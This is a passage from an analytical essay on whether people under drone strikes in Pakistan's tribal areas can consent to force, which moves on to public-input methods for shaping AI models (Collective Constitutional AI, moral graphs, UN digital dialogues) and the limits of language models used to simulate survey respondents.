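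Supporters of armed groups are a harder case. Wrongdoers should not have a say in whether someone stops them, and Parry mentions a broad definition of wrongdoers that includes their supporters and those who profit from the abuse. In a place like FATA, that definition would be easy to misuse. The elder whom the Taliban forced to rent them a room might look like a supporter, and the attacker would probably decide who counts as one. It is safer to exclude only people who take part in the violence, because sympathisers who stay at home still have a right not to be bombed.

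**People elsewhere whom a strike would protect**, such as Afghans across the border or shoppers in Peshawar, are also affected. Their safety can be a reason for the strike, but if each of them had an equal vote, a few large cities could always outvote the valley where the strike would take place. They can also refuse to let their safety be used to justify it. Parry suggests that the British protesters who chanted "Not in My Name" before the 2003 invasion of Iraq made the war slightly harder to justify, because its supporters could no longer cite the protesters' safety.

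Children can neither consent nor refuse. McMahan and Helen Frowe, another philosopher of war, argue on this basis against requiring consent, because any large population will include children who have not refused rescue. But those children have not accepted the risks of a rescue either. Parents can accept a medical risk for a child only for the child's own benefit, and it would be odd if a village meeting had more power over children than their parents have. Most of the people killed at the school in Minab were children, and a survey of adults would have left them out.

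### When hardship lowers what people ask for

The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain what he called adaptive preferences. The fox cannot reach the grapes, so it decides that they are sour. People, too, can stop wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said their health was poor or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows said the same, though they were probably no healthier. If the government had relied on these answers, it would have sent most of the medical help to the men.

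Adaptation could also affect answers about force. A person who has known only the army, the Taliban and drones may have stopped hoping for courts, and may call the most accurate weapon good. Opposition could come from adaptation too. Parry imagines North Koreans who reject rescue because they believe the Kim family has a divine right to rule them, and doubts that this refusal could make an intervention wrong. But Parry also sees a dilemma, since it is disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they cannot judge their own lives, and perhaps worse to leave them to suffer because of beliefs that oppression gave them.

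Outsiders can dismiss any unwelcome answer by claiming that people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances. A defender of drones could say that opponents had absorbed Taliban propaganda, and a critic could say that despair had led supporters to welcome the strikes. Both might be right about some people, but neither could tell from a poll which ones.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that poor women who seem to accept bad treatment are often making a sensible trade-off. When development workers suspect that women's preferences have adapted to deprivation, she argues, they should talk with the women instead of deciding for them. A woman who eats last may believe that she deserves less, or she may be keeping the peace with a husband she depends on. Better options would quickly change what she does if she is keeping the peace,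 but perhaps not if she believes she deserves less.

By that test, a resident of FATA who preferred drones to artillery but still wanted Pakistan's ordinary laws and courts would have been making a trade-off.

If interviewers suspect adaptation, that is a fairly good reason to offer people more than they ask for, but a poor reason to impose a danger they reject. An aid agency that thinks people are asking for too little can offer extra food or medicine, which they can turn down. But if an air force decides that people have refused rescue only because of hardship, and goes ahead with it, it exposes them to missiles without their consent.

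### Speaking for people nobody can reach

When researchers cannot ask the people themselves, Parry suggests consulting proxies, such as a representative sample, the diaspora, or people elsewhere who have lived through a similar intervention. If nobody can obtain actual consent, Renzo would first look for decisions the community has already made, according to Parry's summary of *Revolution and Intervention*. A hospital should not give blood to an unconscious patient who has a refusal tattooed on his chest, and a political community could similarly record in a treaty when it would accept foreign help. Without such a record, interveners should work out what the community would choose given its own values.

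Predicting what people would choose is much riskier for FATA than for one patient. A doctor may know the patient's religion, but the people of Waziristan shared no single set of commitments that a stranger could have used to predict their answer. Interveners would also be predicting an answer they wanted to hear.

Allen Buchanan proposes using limited force to create a ceasefire, asking people what they want once they can speak freely, and going further only if they agree. This would produce better answers than guessing, but Parry worries that by the time an army has made it safe to answer freely, it may already have done everything it came to do. A campaign of air strikes could not have created these conditions in FATA, because aircraft cannot make it safe for people to speak freely in public.

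In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners take them, and that privileged people who speak for others often strengthen their own position. But she does not conclude that they should keep quiet, since silence also has effects. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, to be accountable for what they say, and to look at the effects of their words.

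Wendy Salkin argues that someone can become a group's representative without being elected, simply because an audience treats them as one. A journalist who quotes one elder as the voice of Waziristan helps give that elder the role, whether or not anyone in Waziristan agreed. Salkin holds that such representatives have duties to the people they speak for, including consulting them and tolerating their criticism.

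Tribal elders in FATA had a recognised role and knew their villages well, but had their own reasons to want the Taliban gone. Political parties had the advantage of competing for support, but could not legally operate in FATA until 2011. Charities could describe their clients' suffering in detail, as Reprieve did, but had no mandate from residents who wanted the strikes to continue. Women were at a disadvantage with all three because men mostly spoke for them.

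Such representatives can pass on evidence and demand a hearing for others, and it is usually better to listen to several of them than to nobody. None of them can accept a lethal risk for people who have not authorised it. A report that people refuse deserves more weight than an equally uncertain report that they approve, because a commander who wrongly believes that people approve may kill someone, whereas a commander can ask again after a mistaken report of refusal.

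### What the law fixes whatever people say

Under the law of war, local people's approval does not make an attack on civilians lawful. A villager who welcomes a strike is still a civilian, and commanders must count that villager's expected death in full when they judge proportionality. Local support does not count as a military advantage either. The law is therefore stricter than the view of Parry and Bowen, who would give less weight to risks that people had accepted.

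The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 also says that protected civilians cannot renounce their rights under it. The drafters knew from the Second World War that people in an enemy's power could be pressured into signing away their rights. The rule mainly covers civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupier, so it would not have applied to most people living under drones in FATA. But the same concern applies there, because armed men surrounding a resident could have pressured them into approving almost anything.

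McMahan thinks that some civilians who share responsibility for an unjust war may, in rare cases, lose their moral protection from attack. But he argues that the law should be simpler than morality, because soldiers on both sides nearly always believe their cause is just, and the wrong side could also use any legal exception. He therefore supports an absolute legal ban on intentional attacks on civilians and a strict limit on killing them as a side effect. An exception for consent would be just as easy to abuse, since an army could commission a poll in a village it controlled.

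Under the law, a foreign force does not violate a state's sovereignty if the government consents to its presence, though the force must still obey the rules on attacks. Pakistani governments condemned the American strikes in public, but Pervez Musharraf, president until 2008, later acknowledged agreeing to a few. The people of FATA could vote for a parliament, but its laws did not apply to them, so their government's agreement is very weak evidence that they agreed.

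Public opinion enters the law most directly through the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The delegates could not agree whether residents who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Martens proposed a statement that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain protected by custom, the laws of humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience". Later treaties have repeated it in slightly different words.

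In its narrowest reading, the Martens Clause means only that an army may not treat the absence of a treaty ban as permission, because customary law still applies. In a broader reading, judges should choose the more humane interpretation when a rule is unclear. In the broadest reading, the public conscience is itself a source of law, so widespread revulsion could make a weapon illegal. Few states have accepted this view. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not rule that the public conscience had outlawed nuclear weapons.

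Human Rights Watch has cited opinion polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. Polls are unreliable here, since the answers vary with the wording and most respondents live far from any war. The Martens Clause also does not specify whose conscience counts, or how many people must share an objection. If courts came to accept evidence of public conscience, it should include testimony from people who have lived where a weapon was used. But their approval could not make a forbidden attack lawful, because the clause only adds protection where treaties leave a gap.

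## How do AI developers collect public values, and has it worked in a conflict?

AI developers have asked a few thousand people, mostly online and far from any war, how their models should behave. The United Nations and peace groups have used related software to consult people in Libya, Yemen, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Those dialogues found wide agreement among participants, but the results went to mediators and politicians and did not change any AI system.

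### Collective Constitutional AI

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to shape its behaviour. In the most common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of these comparisons with a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers train on those judgements. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of thousands of workers.

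Anthropic's staff had put together the company's own constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting members of the public write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Screening questions removed people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends.
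2. Participants used a web page to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not change. This left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other, so strong opposition in either group was enough to sink a statement.
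5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723, which takes just over 85 per cent agreement if both groups agree equally.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
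7. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine areas of a standard test and did equally well at maths and language. But it matched Americans' political opinions 2 or 3 points less closely across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their views. Similarly, a resident's opinion of air strikes does not determine how that resident would want a chatbot to answer questions about them.

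Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict.

The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with AI because pilot runs without the filter had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But if the filter removed a share similar to the other 42 per cent, a principle with 85 per cent support in the sample could have had anywhere from 49 to 91 per cent support in the whole population.

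Multiplying the two groups' scores gives the smaller group power to block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule. But the multiplication does not protect a minority that is too small for the software to recognise as a group. If 50 of the 386 people in the smaller group had rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still have scored about 0.87 and gone into the constitution.

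Step 3 would matter a lot in a war. The researchers removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution cannot give a chatbot that ability. A resident of North Waziristan might ask for no drones over funerals, or for compensation. A moderator following the same rule would have to delete both requests.

### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticised this approach for collecting comments instead of values. They cited "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which give a model little guidance. An OpenAI programme on democratic input supported their alternative, moral graph elicitation. They tested it on 500 Americans, recruited through the online panel Prolific to match the population by age, sex and politics.

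Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. It then listed those things on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

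GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a character moved from one card's value to another's, and each participant judged whether the characters in three of these stories had become wiser. When most participants agreed that a character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which passes votes along the arrows. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgements.

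The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 89 per cent thought their value ended up in a fair position. The researchers also had similar samples vote on statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and these participants rated that process lower on every relevant question.

The researchers also found some evidence that the method can bring out the knowledge of people with direct experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple vote count. If this happened reliably, the views of people who had lived under drones might rise in the same way even if they were few. But this is one value on one subject, and it rose because other participants recognised it as wise, which people in Lahore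 might not do for a view from Miranshah.

The method would have particular difficulty with the farmer's rule against killing without a trial. GPT-4 is instructed to ask what good a rule protects. The farmer might say that an accused man should have the chance to answer the charge, and the card would record this as something to pay attention to. But the farmer meant the rule as a limit on what anyone may do, which is a much stronger claim.

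GPT-4 also chose which changes in values to write stories about, and was instructed to make them look like plausible gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce the model's own bias. They had not tried the method in very different cultures or yet trained a model on the results. They also say they have no answer for conflicts in which one side can gain power only if the other loses it, and a war over who governs a district is usually that kind of conflict.

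### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise about the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their rankings. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. One of the company's models then ranked the same replies by applying those rules. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

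The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. If the figure counts pairs of replies, guessing would score 50 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that it trained the ranking model on human preferences, so the model may have been predicting what people like as well as applying the rules.

Researchers and a second AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI staff reviewed alongside safety policy and product plans. The company adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

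*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) used the same participants to find out why people preferred one reply to another. For each request, participants rated possible features of a reply from −10 to 10 and could suggest their own. The researchers published about 15,000 of these criteria and a shorter version with at most four compatible ones per request. In a follow-up with 982 people, the criteria correctly predicted a person's choice between two new replies a little over 60 per cent of the time. They predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75 per cent of pairs.

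One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version contains neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Anyone who used only that version to write rules for a divided district would not learn that participants had disagreed about including religious context.

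### What a displaced family would need to take part

Suppose a family of eight from Mir Ali has fled to a rented room in Bannu. They speak Pashto, and only the eldest son owns a smartphone and reads English. An American online panel would include none of them. If researchers brought Collective Constitutional AI to Bannu unchanged, the screening questions would exclude anyone who had never heard of generative AI. In OpenAI's exercise, the son could write his reasons in Pashto but would have to read the replies in English. In either exercise, only he could take part, and his mother's views would reach the developer only if he chose to pass them on.

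All three methods also assume that people can answer safely. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both published their participants' answers for other researchers to use, with names removed in the American study. Removing names may not be enough to protect people in Bannu. GPT-4's interviews sometimes included requests for personal stories, and a story about which cousin had served tea to which fighter could identify a family to anyone from the same village.

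Huang and colleagues suggest putting more effort into explaining AI to communities that have seen little of it, and adapting the process to their language and customs. The suggestion is sensible, but they had not tested it.

With an AI interviewer that spoke Pashto, participants would not need to read. In *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025), Wählisch and Kufus, who have both worked on digital dialogues for the UN, list conversational "survey bots" among the current uses of AI in this field. They also recommend running complex software on a remote server while participants use something simple, such as WhatsApp. Speech might also suit discussions of values better than typing. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues argue that typed conversation makes values hard to express, although the 12 participants in their workshops were researchers recruited through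 academic networks, who are more used to writing than most people.

A machine has some advantages over a human interviewer. It can ask a question in the same words every time, and it has no family ties in the area. Wählisch and Kufus cite research in which some users of mental health chatbots preferred them to people for being patient and nonjudgmental. But a machine that interviews by voice has to capture what a person says and usually send it elsewhere for processing. When a researcher interviewed students from Waziristan in 2009, none of them would allow a recording. A voice can identify a speaker even without a name, and a relative in the same room can hear the answers.

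A fair test would randomly assign Pashto speakers to a human or an AI interviewer, then compare how many refused, how many stopped partway and what they said about dangerous subjects. It should also check the software's transcripts against transcripts made by native speakers from Waziristan, because software that accurately transcribes a broadcaster's Pashto may make mistakes with an elderly farmer's. These errors would be worst for the people whom written surveys already miss.

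### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented use of these methods in a war. Between April and July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Their method developed from a project for the same OpenAI programme that had supported the moral graph.

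The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides. Each side first held its own dialogue, with about 100 participants in total across the three, and about 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should take the risk of beginning without any sign of goodwill from the others.

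Every dialogue followed the same steps. Participants anonymously answered open questions on a platform called Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Software picked the answers most likely to win support on every side, an approach called bridging. A language model condensed these into a few clear statements, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers corrected them. All participants could then vote on the final statements.

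In the separate dialogues, participants on each side discussed what they would not do and what they would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Israeli Jews had also said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October. Some organisers worried that this would prevent any discussion of its causes, so they agreed that participants could explain the attack but not call it morally right.

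The joint dialogue produced ten statements. The table gives the share who agreed on whichever side agreed least.

| Statement | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Create an international fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
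| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| **To residents of the region** | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

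Participants also ranked the five demands to world leaders. A demand earned one point each time a participant ranked it first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The demand for a ceasefire and hostage release averaged 0.88 points, so at least three quarters of participants, averaged over the three sides, must have ranked it first. Getting that result during the war was an achievement, because many peacebuilders had doubted that a joint dialogue could work at all.

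However, the participants were all volunteers who were already peacebuilders. The dialogue left out Israelis and Palestinians who wanted the war to continue, and it could easily miss people in refugee camps or without a reliable connection. Of the five demands to world leaders, the one with the highest agreement was to include civil society, which the participants themselves belonged to. Konya and colleagues say that the results do not represent the two populations.

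They also warn that bridging tends to favour bland statements. Nearly all peacebuilders would condemn violence, but negotiators need to know who would control a crossing or which prisoners would go free. The demand to end the occupation was more specific, and it had the lowest agreement of the ten. Without a comparison group, the project also cannot show that the software found more agreement than a good human mediator would have. However, the language model took only hours to produce summaries that can take negotiators months.

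Participants could use Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic or English. Software translated their answers live, and nobody checked the translations before the other participants voted. Language models can also give different answers about the same war in different languages. Wählisch and Kufus cite a study in which an older OpenAI model, asked about Israeli air strikes, gave casualty figures on average 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

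### Votes that nobody cast

In a dialogue with 120 people, each question may produce 120 answers, too many for anyone to judge in a few minutes. Each participant therefore votes on a small sample, and software estimates the other votes using a technique called matrix completion. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer, and most of the table is blank at first. If people who agree with one answer usually agree with another, someone who agreed with the first but never saw the second would probably agree with it too.

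Konya and colleagues used a similar model, taken from the Community Notes feature on X, to help rank the statements. Its formula shows how this kind of inference works:

predicted vote = μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ × *f*ₛ

A full "agree" counts as 1 and a full "disagree" as −1. The first term, μ, is how readily people agree in general. The next two adjust for how agreeable this person is and how popular this statement is. The last term multiplies the person's position on the main dispute by the statement's position, so it is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

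Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.2 for everyone, and the statement "The army should leave our district" has a position of 0.7. A critic of the army with a position of 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.76 and probably agrees. A supporter at −0.8 gets −0.36 and probably disagrees.

A third person has cast only two votes. With so little data, the software keeps this person's position close to zero and predicts about 0.2, a weak "agree" that reflects only how other people voted.

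The estimates of missing votes are therefore least reliable for people who have voted little and whose views differ from everyone else's. If a few women from a refugee camp join a dialogue and soon lose their connection, their estimated votes will move closer to those of the people who stayed online. The software could then report agreement across groups on statements the women never voted on.

The software also predicts poorly when a new statement divides people who previously voted alike. The shopkeeper, the teacher and the farmer all opposed American strikes for different reasons, and would disagree about accurate Pakistani strikes. Unless enough people like them have voted on that question, the software will probably predict the same answer for all three. If people vote insincerely out of fear, its predictions for everyone else will reflect those insincere votes.

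Konya and colleagues guarded against such errors by using no inference in the final vote. A wrong estimate could not add false agreement to the final results, but it could still have removed a good statement before anyone voted on it. Inference only fills in missing answers for people who took part. Estimating the views of people who never took part, for instance by simulating them with a language model, is a much bigger step.

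### Libya and Yemen

The UN had already used Remesh for several years. OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) describes a two-day online consultation that the office held in June 2020. More than 500 Yemenis spent three hours discussing a possible ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian needs. According to Operation 1325's *Mass Consultations in Yemen* (2020), the participants represented political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society. This made the talks less dependent on armed men, but Yemenis who belonged to no organisation had little chance of taking part.

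UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, held a two-hour dialogue on 16 October 2020 with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, some of them abroad. UNSMIL reported that the vast majority agreed the conflict had no military solution. Participants most often answered "war" when asked what would happen if the current peace efforts failed.

UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) gives figures from a later session, in which 76 per cent of participants supported holding national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69 per cent wanted a single interim government before then. Every participant supported the ceasefire that the warring sides had signed the previous October. UNSMIL did not report whether these percentages included estimated votes. Chitral News reports that only about half of those who joined the Libyan dialogues kept answering until the end, so some results may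 be based on far fewer than 1,000 people.

Libya did not hold the elections in December 2021. The participants' answers may still have been accurate, but a clear majority can achieve little when armed factions and politicians would rather wait. It is also unclear whether the dialogues helped bring about the ceasefire. Enterprise, summarising a Washington Post report, says negotiators received the responses as the mass opinion of the public. The sides signed the ceasefire a week after the October dialogue, but they may well have been about to sign it anyway.

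The UN has since consulted more widely in Libya. According to New Kerala (2026), a "structured dialogue" with about 120 members, 35 per cent of them women, ran from December 2025 to June 2026 and drew on consultations with more than 10,000 people. UNSMIL says more than 3,200 young Libyans contributed through an online platform. The platform was for people aged 18 to 35 living inside the country, according to Libya Update's *United Nations Mission launches a digital platform* (2025). Refugees could not use it, although Libyans abroad could join the dialogues of 2020 and 2021.

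### Is it better to ask some people than nobody?

Konya and colleagues argue that if they had waited for a representative sample of Israelis and Palestinians, there would have been no dialogue in 2024. Similarly, if Huang and colleagues had not asked 1,002 Americans, the only constitution would have been the one Anthropic's staff chose. The public's version contained ideas that the company's lacked, and the model trained on it was less biased.

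This argument works well when the aim is to discover a harm that planners have missed, because a few witnesses can be enough, as they were in the drone interviews. It is much weaker when the result is a percentage. Suppose that 30 per cent of a district is online, and 80 per cent of those people want an aid agency to move everyone to a camp before an expected attack, but only 30 per cent of the others want to go. True support is 45 per cent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30), but an online consultation would put it at 80 per cent. The agency would then go ahead with apparent public support, when it might have hesitated if it had asked nobody. Such gaps in access are realistic. In Colombia at the end of 2020, according to Wählisch and Kufus, about two thirds of people in towns had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in the countryside.

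The people who commission a consultation can also easily forget its limits. UNSMIL said openly that its October 2020 dialogue was with young people, which is very different from describing it as "the mass opinion of the public." None of these projects measured whether the people they left out were better or worse off afterward, so the claim that partial consultation helps everyone is untested.

Wählisch and Kufus recommend combining online and face-to-face methods, and studying who has access before choosing any software. In the version Konya and colleagues propose, a varied but unrepresentative group would write and refine the statements online. Interviewers would then put the final vote to a representative sample by telephone and in person, including people in refugee camps and rural areas. In Waziristan, the son with the smartphone could help write the statements, and an interviewer could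 read them in Pashto to his mother. She would still be choosing among statements that other people had written, so the interviewer should also ask her what they had left out.

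## Can a language model stand in for people who cannot be reached?

Some researchers have proposed asking a language model what people like the son and his mother would say, instead of interviewing them. They describe a person by age, sex, home district and so on, and have the model answer a survey question as that person. They repeat this with many descriptions that together match the population, then analyse the answers as if they had come from a survey. This would be a quick, cheap and safe way to survey people behind a front line, provided the answers were right. In tests, models have often summarised the opinions of well-studied populations fairly well, but they do worse on poorer and less connected countries, and hardly anyone has tested them on people in a war.

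### Where the idea came from

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the case for using a language model as a stand-in for people in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write about partisans, predict votes and answer closed survey questions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) explains that, for the closed questions, they gave the model a real respondent's other answers and had it fill in a missing one. Its predictions agreed fairly well with what people had said. But the model had a good deal of real information about each person, which nobody has for a family that no interviewer has met.

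Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) recount the early objections in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions resembled those of some groups more than those of others. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers misrepresented how much people differ, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the answers changed with the order and labels of the options. *The threat of analytic flexibility* compared many set-ups and found that those that most often beat a benchmark of real data mostly used little or no demographic information, even though the method is supposed to work by describing people to the model.

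### Good totals, poor individuals

In one of the most thorough recent tests, Chen and colleagues gave two Claude models and two Llama models the characteristics of real respondents and had them predict each person's answers to 10 questions about American attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table, at 59 per cent correct. On values, the table was correct about 39 per cent of the time and the models between 17 and 28 per cent.

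This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the table came from real answers to the same questions. Where nobody can run a survey, there is no such table. A poor guess might then be the best one available, but nobody could check it.

A poll needs totals rather than individual guesses, and Chen and colleagues got much better totals from the models when they asked for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which researchers ask a model what share of a population would choose each option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains why this can work better than having a model play one person at a time. In its example, a model correctly described a group's answers as splitting 70 to 30. If a model playing individuals always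 gives the most likely answer, a thousand calls will all return that answer instead of reproducing the split.

A model's estimate of how many people hold a view is one informed guess, like an expert's, and simulating more respondents does not improve it. Suppose a model estimates support for a policy at 80 per cent when true support is 40. A thousand simulated answers would still show support near 80 per cent, with an apparent margin of error of 2.5 points.

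*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reports that simulated people also vary too little within each group, particularly if the group is marginalised. This makes differences between groups look much more important than they are. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in Chen and colleagues' simulations they explained up to 67 per cent. If every simulated Wazir said yes to a question and every simulated Dawar said no, tribe would explain all the variation in their answers, and a planner might see a tribal conflict that did not exist. When Chen and colleagues used simulated answers to find which group felt most strongly about something, they picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

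The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. More capable models released since then may do better. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that a statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated respondents, so the newer models would have to beat that method too.

### People who write little online

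*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from nine older open models with real survey answers from 59 countries. The models were more accurate for North America, Europe and Australia than for Iraq, Egypt and Jordan, and most were more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. More than 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trusted their families completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans. The most accurate model predicted around 40 per cent for both. On more than half the questions, its simulated Iraqi answers were closer to the answers of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

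A plausible reason is that models learn from text, and much of the text online comes from richer countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that a model asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers close to those of people in Catholic Europe. Jian and colleagues' correlations cannot prove this explanation, but if it is right, models would probably do poorly at simulating people in the tribal areas, where many had never been to school and so would have written little of that text.

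Changing the language of the question can make a model's answers more accurate. When asked in English whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first, one model gave freedom a probability of 100 per cent. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79 per cent, much closer to the 90 per cent of real Jordanians who chose security. However, Llama 3 models became less accurate in Arabic.

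*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that language also affects newer models' own judgements about a war. Three models rated the same 20 statements about Ukraine in 112 languages, and Chupilkin scored the results from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may be responsible, but did not trace the effect to that text. A simulated resident of Mir Ali might likewise give different opinions in Pashto, Urdu and English, and only answers from real residents could show which to believe.

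When people write little about themselves, a model has to rely on what others have written about them. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) simulated members of six small societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Their software searched the web for what characterised each people, wrote a profile from the results, and had GPT-3.5 play economic games as a member of that society. The simulated players broadly resembled real ones where there was data to compare. But if a profile describes a people as generous sharers, a model following it will probably share, whether or not the description is fair. The paper presents the method as preparation for research with people, which seems the right use for it.

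A model trained on summaries of a population can also caricature it. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) trained a version of a small model for each of 16 countries, using only whether the country's published scores on six traits, such as trust and patience, were positive or negative. The United States was positive on all six and Mexico negative on all six, so the Mexican version learned to prefer exactly the answers that the American version learned to reject. On new questions, the versions still differed in trust, but it remained unclear whether their answers matched those of real respondents.

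### A simulated refugee

The closest thing to a test on people displaced by war is "Ask Amina", described in *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), written for the UN University. Amina is an imaginary middle-aged woman from Sudan living in the Metche refugee camp in Chad. Software collected dozens of reports by aid agencies and researchers, along with literature, local news and social media posts, and a language model used them to answer questions as Amina. Albrecht asked 20 questions based on four surveys that were not in the collection, and 16 of the model's answers matched the most common answer among real refugees.

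The score is less impressive than it looks. Twelve of the 20 questions were yes-or-no, and "yes" was correct for ten of them. Amina got eight of the twelve right, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got ten. Some questions also overlapped. For example, two were about whether most refugees were women and children.

Most of the questions were about facts, such as where people got their food, so the test provides very little evidence about values. One of the few questions of judgement was about the biggest challenge facing children in the camp. Albrecht marked Amina's answer, education, as correct because 83 per cent of children had no access to school. But refugees could know that and still consider hunger the bigger problem.

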